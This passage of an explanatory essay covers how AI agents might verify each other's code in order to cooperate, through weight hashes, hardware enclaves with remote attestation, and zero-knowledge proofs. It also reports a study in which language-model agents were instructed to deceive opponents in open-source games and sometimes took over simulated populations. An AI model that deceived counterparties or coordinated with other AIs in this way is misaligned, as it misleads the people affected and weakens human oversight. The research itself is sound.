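which is less than 3 if *v* is above 1/2. If successful deception were worth 100 points, the inspection would have to catch 98% of deceivers. Agents would therefore need the most reliable checks for the most valuable deals.

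Even the right code may not show what an AI will do, because a language model's behaviour depends on its weights. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's weights to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) extends the theory from written programs to systems with learned weights, but applying the theory to a real model would still require a way to work out how the weights affect the model's choices.

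Two agents could confirm that they have identical weights, without understanding the weights, by comparing hashes. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file that changes if any part of the file does. But copies of one model can behave very differently if their owners give them different instructions, so the agents would have to compare their instructions too. They would also have to know that the model cooperates with its copies, which matching hashes can't establish.

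### Ways to verify a program

Wei Dai answered that the AIs need to verify only the new AI, while they are building it. He thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. They could build it somewhere both can watch, and transfer their property in small steps so that neither risks much at once. This would prevent a last-minute switch of programs, but both sides would still need to understand the design. Neither could easily rule out that the other had kept some money, or a copy of itself, somewhere else.

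Special hardware could help with existing programs. Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a sealed area that even the computer's operator can't read or change. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware. In a process called remote attestation, another party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to AI agents. The program in the enclave is public, but one of its inputs can stay secret, so an owner could prove that a known safety filter had run without revealing the agent behind it.

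Attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is harmless, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses. Before users can rely on the hash, someone has to audit the source code and confirm that it produces exactly that program. *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that this takes time and more expertise than most users have.

Companies also want to keep their code private. *Zero-knowledge proofs* are cryptographic proofs that something is true without revealing why, so a company could use one to show that its code has a certain property while keeping the code secret. But such a proof concerns a fixed piece of code, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that it does not show that the agent on the other side is running that code. Attestation can show this. An auditor examines the private code and publishes its hash, and the processor confirms that the program it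 is running has the same hash.

With these tools, an agent could verify a stranger's program much faster than a medieval merchant could learn about a stranger's character. But both sides would have to trust the company that made the processor and the auditor who read the code, so they would still depend on human institutions. The method works best when the program controls what the parties exchange. For example, a verified program can release a digital payment when a condition is met, but it can't make a warehouse send the right goods.

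### Language models that read code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models use visible code. They first gave models 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84.2% when they also scrambled the other names in the code. The people who wrote these programs were not trying to fool a reader, so models might do worse on code written to deceive them.

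The researchers then had agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Over ten stages, each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The new program then played ten rounds and could read the opponent's current code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped.

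The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a mixed population in which the more successful types spread. Either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents whose only objective was their own score always took over. Visible code therefore did not reliably lead to cooperation, even though every agent had to run the program it showed.

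The programs also read the opponent's code less as the stages went on. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple rules similar to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. These rules respond to the other side's past behaviour, as the Maghribi traders did, and work only when the parties meet again.
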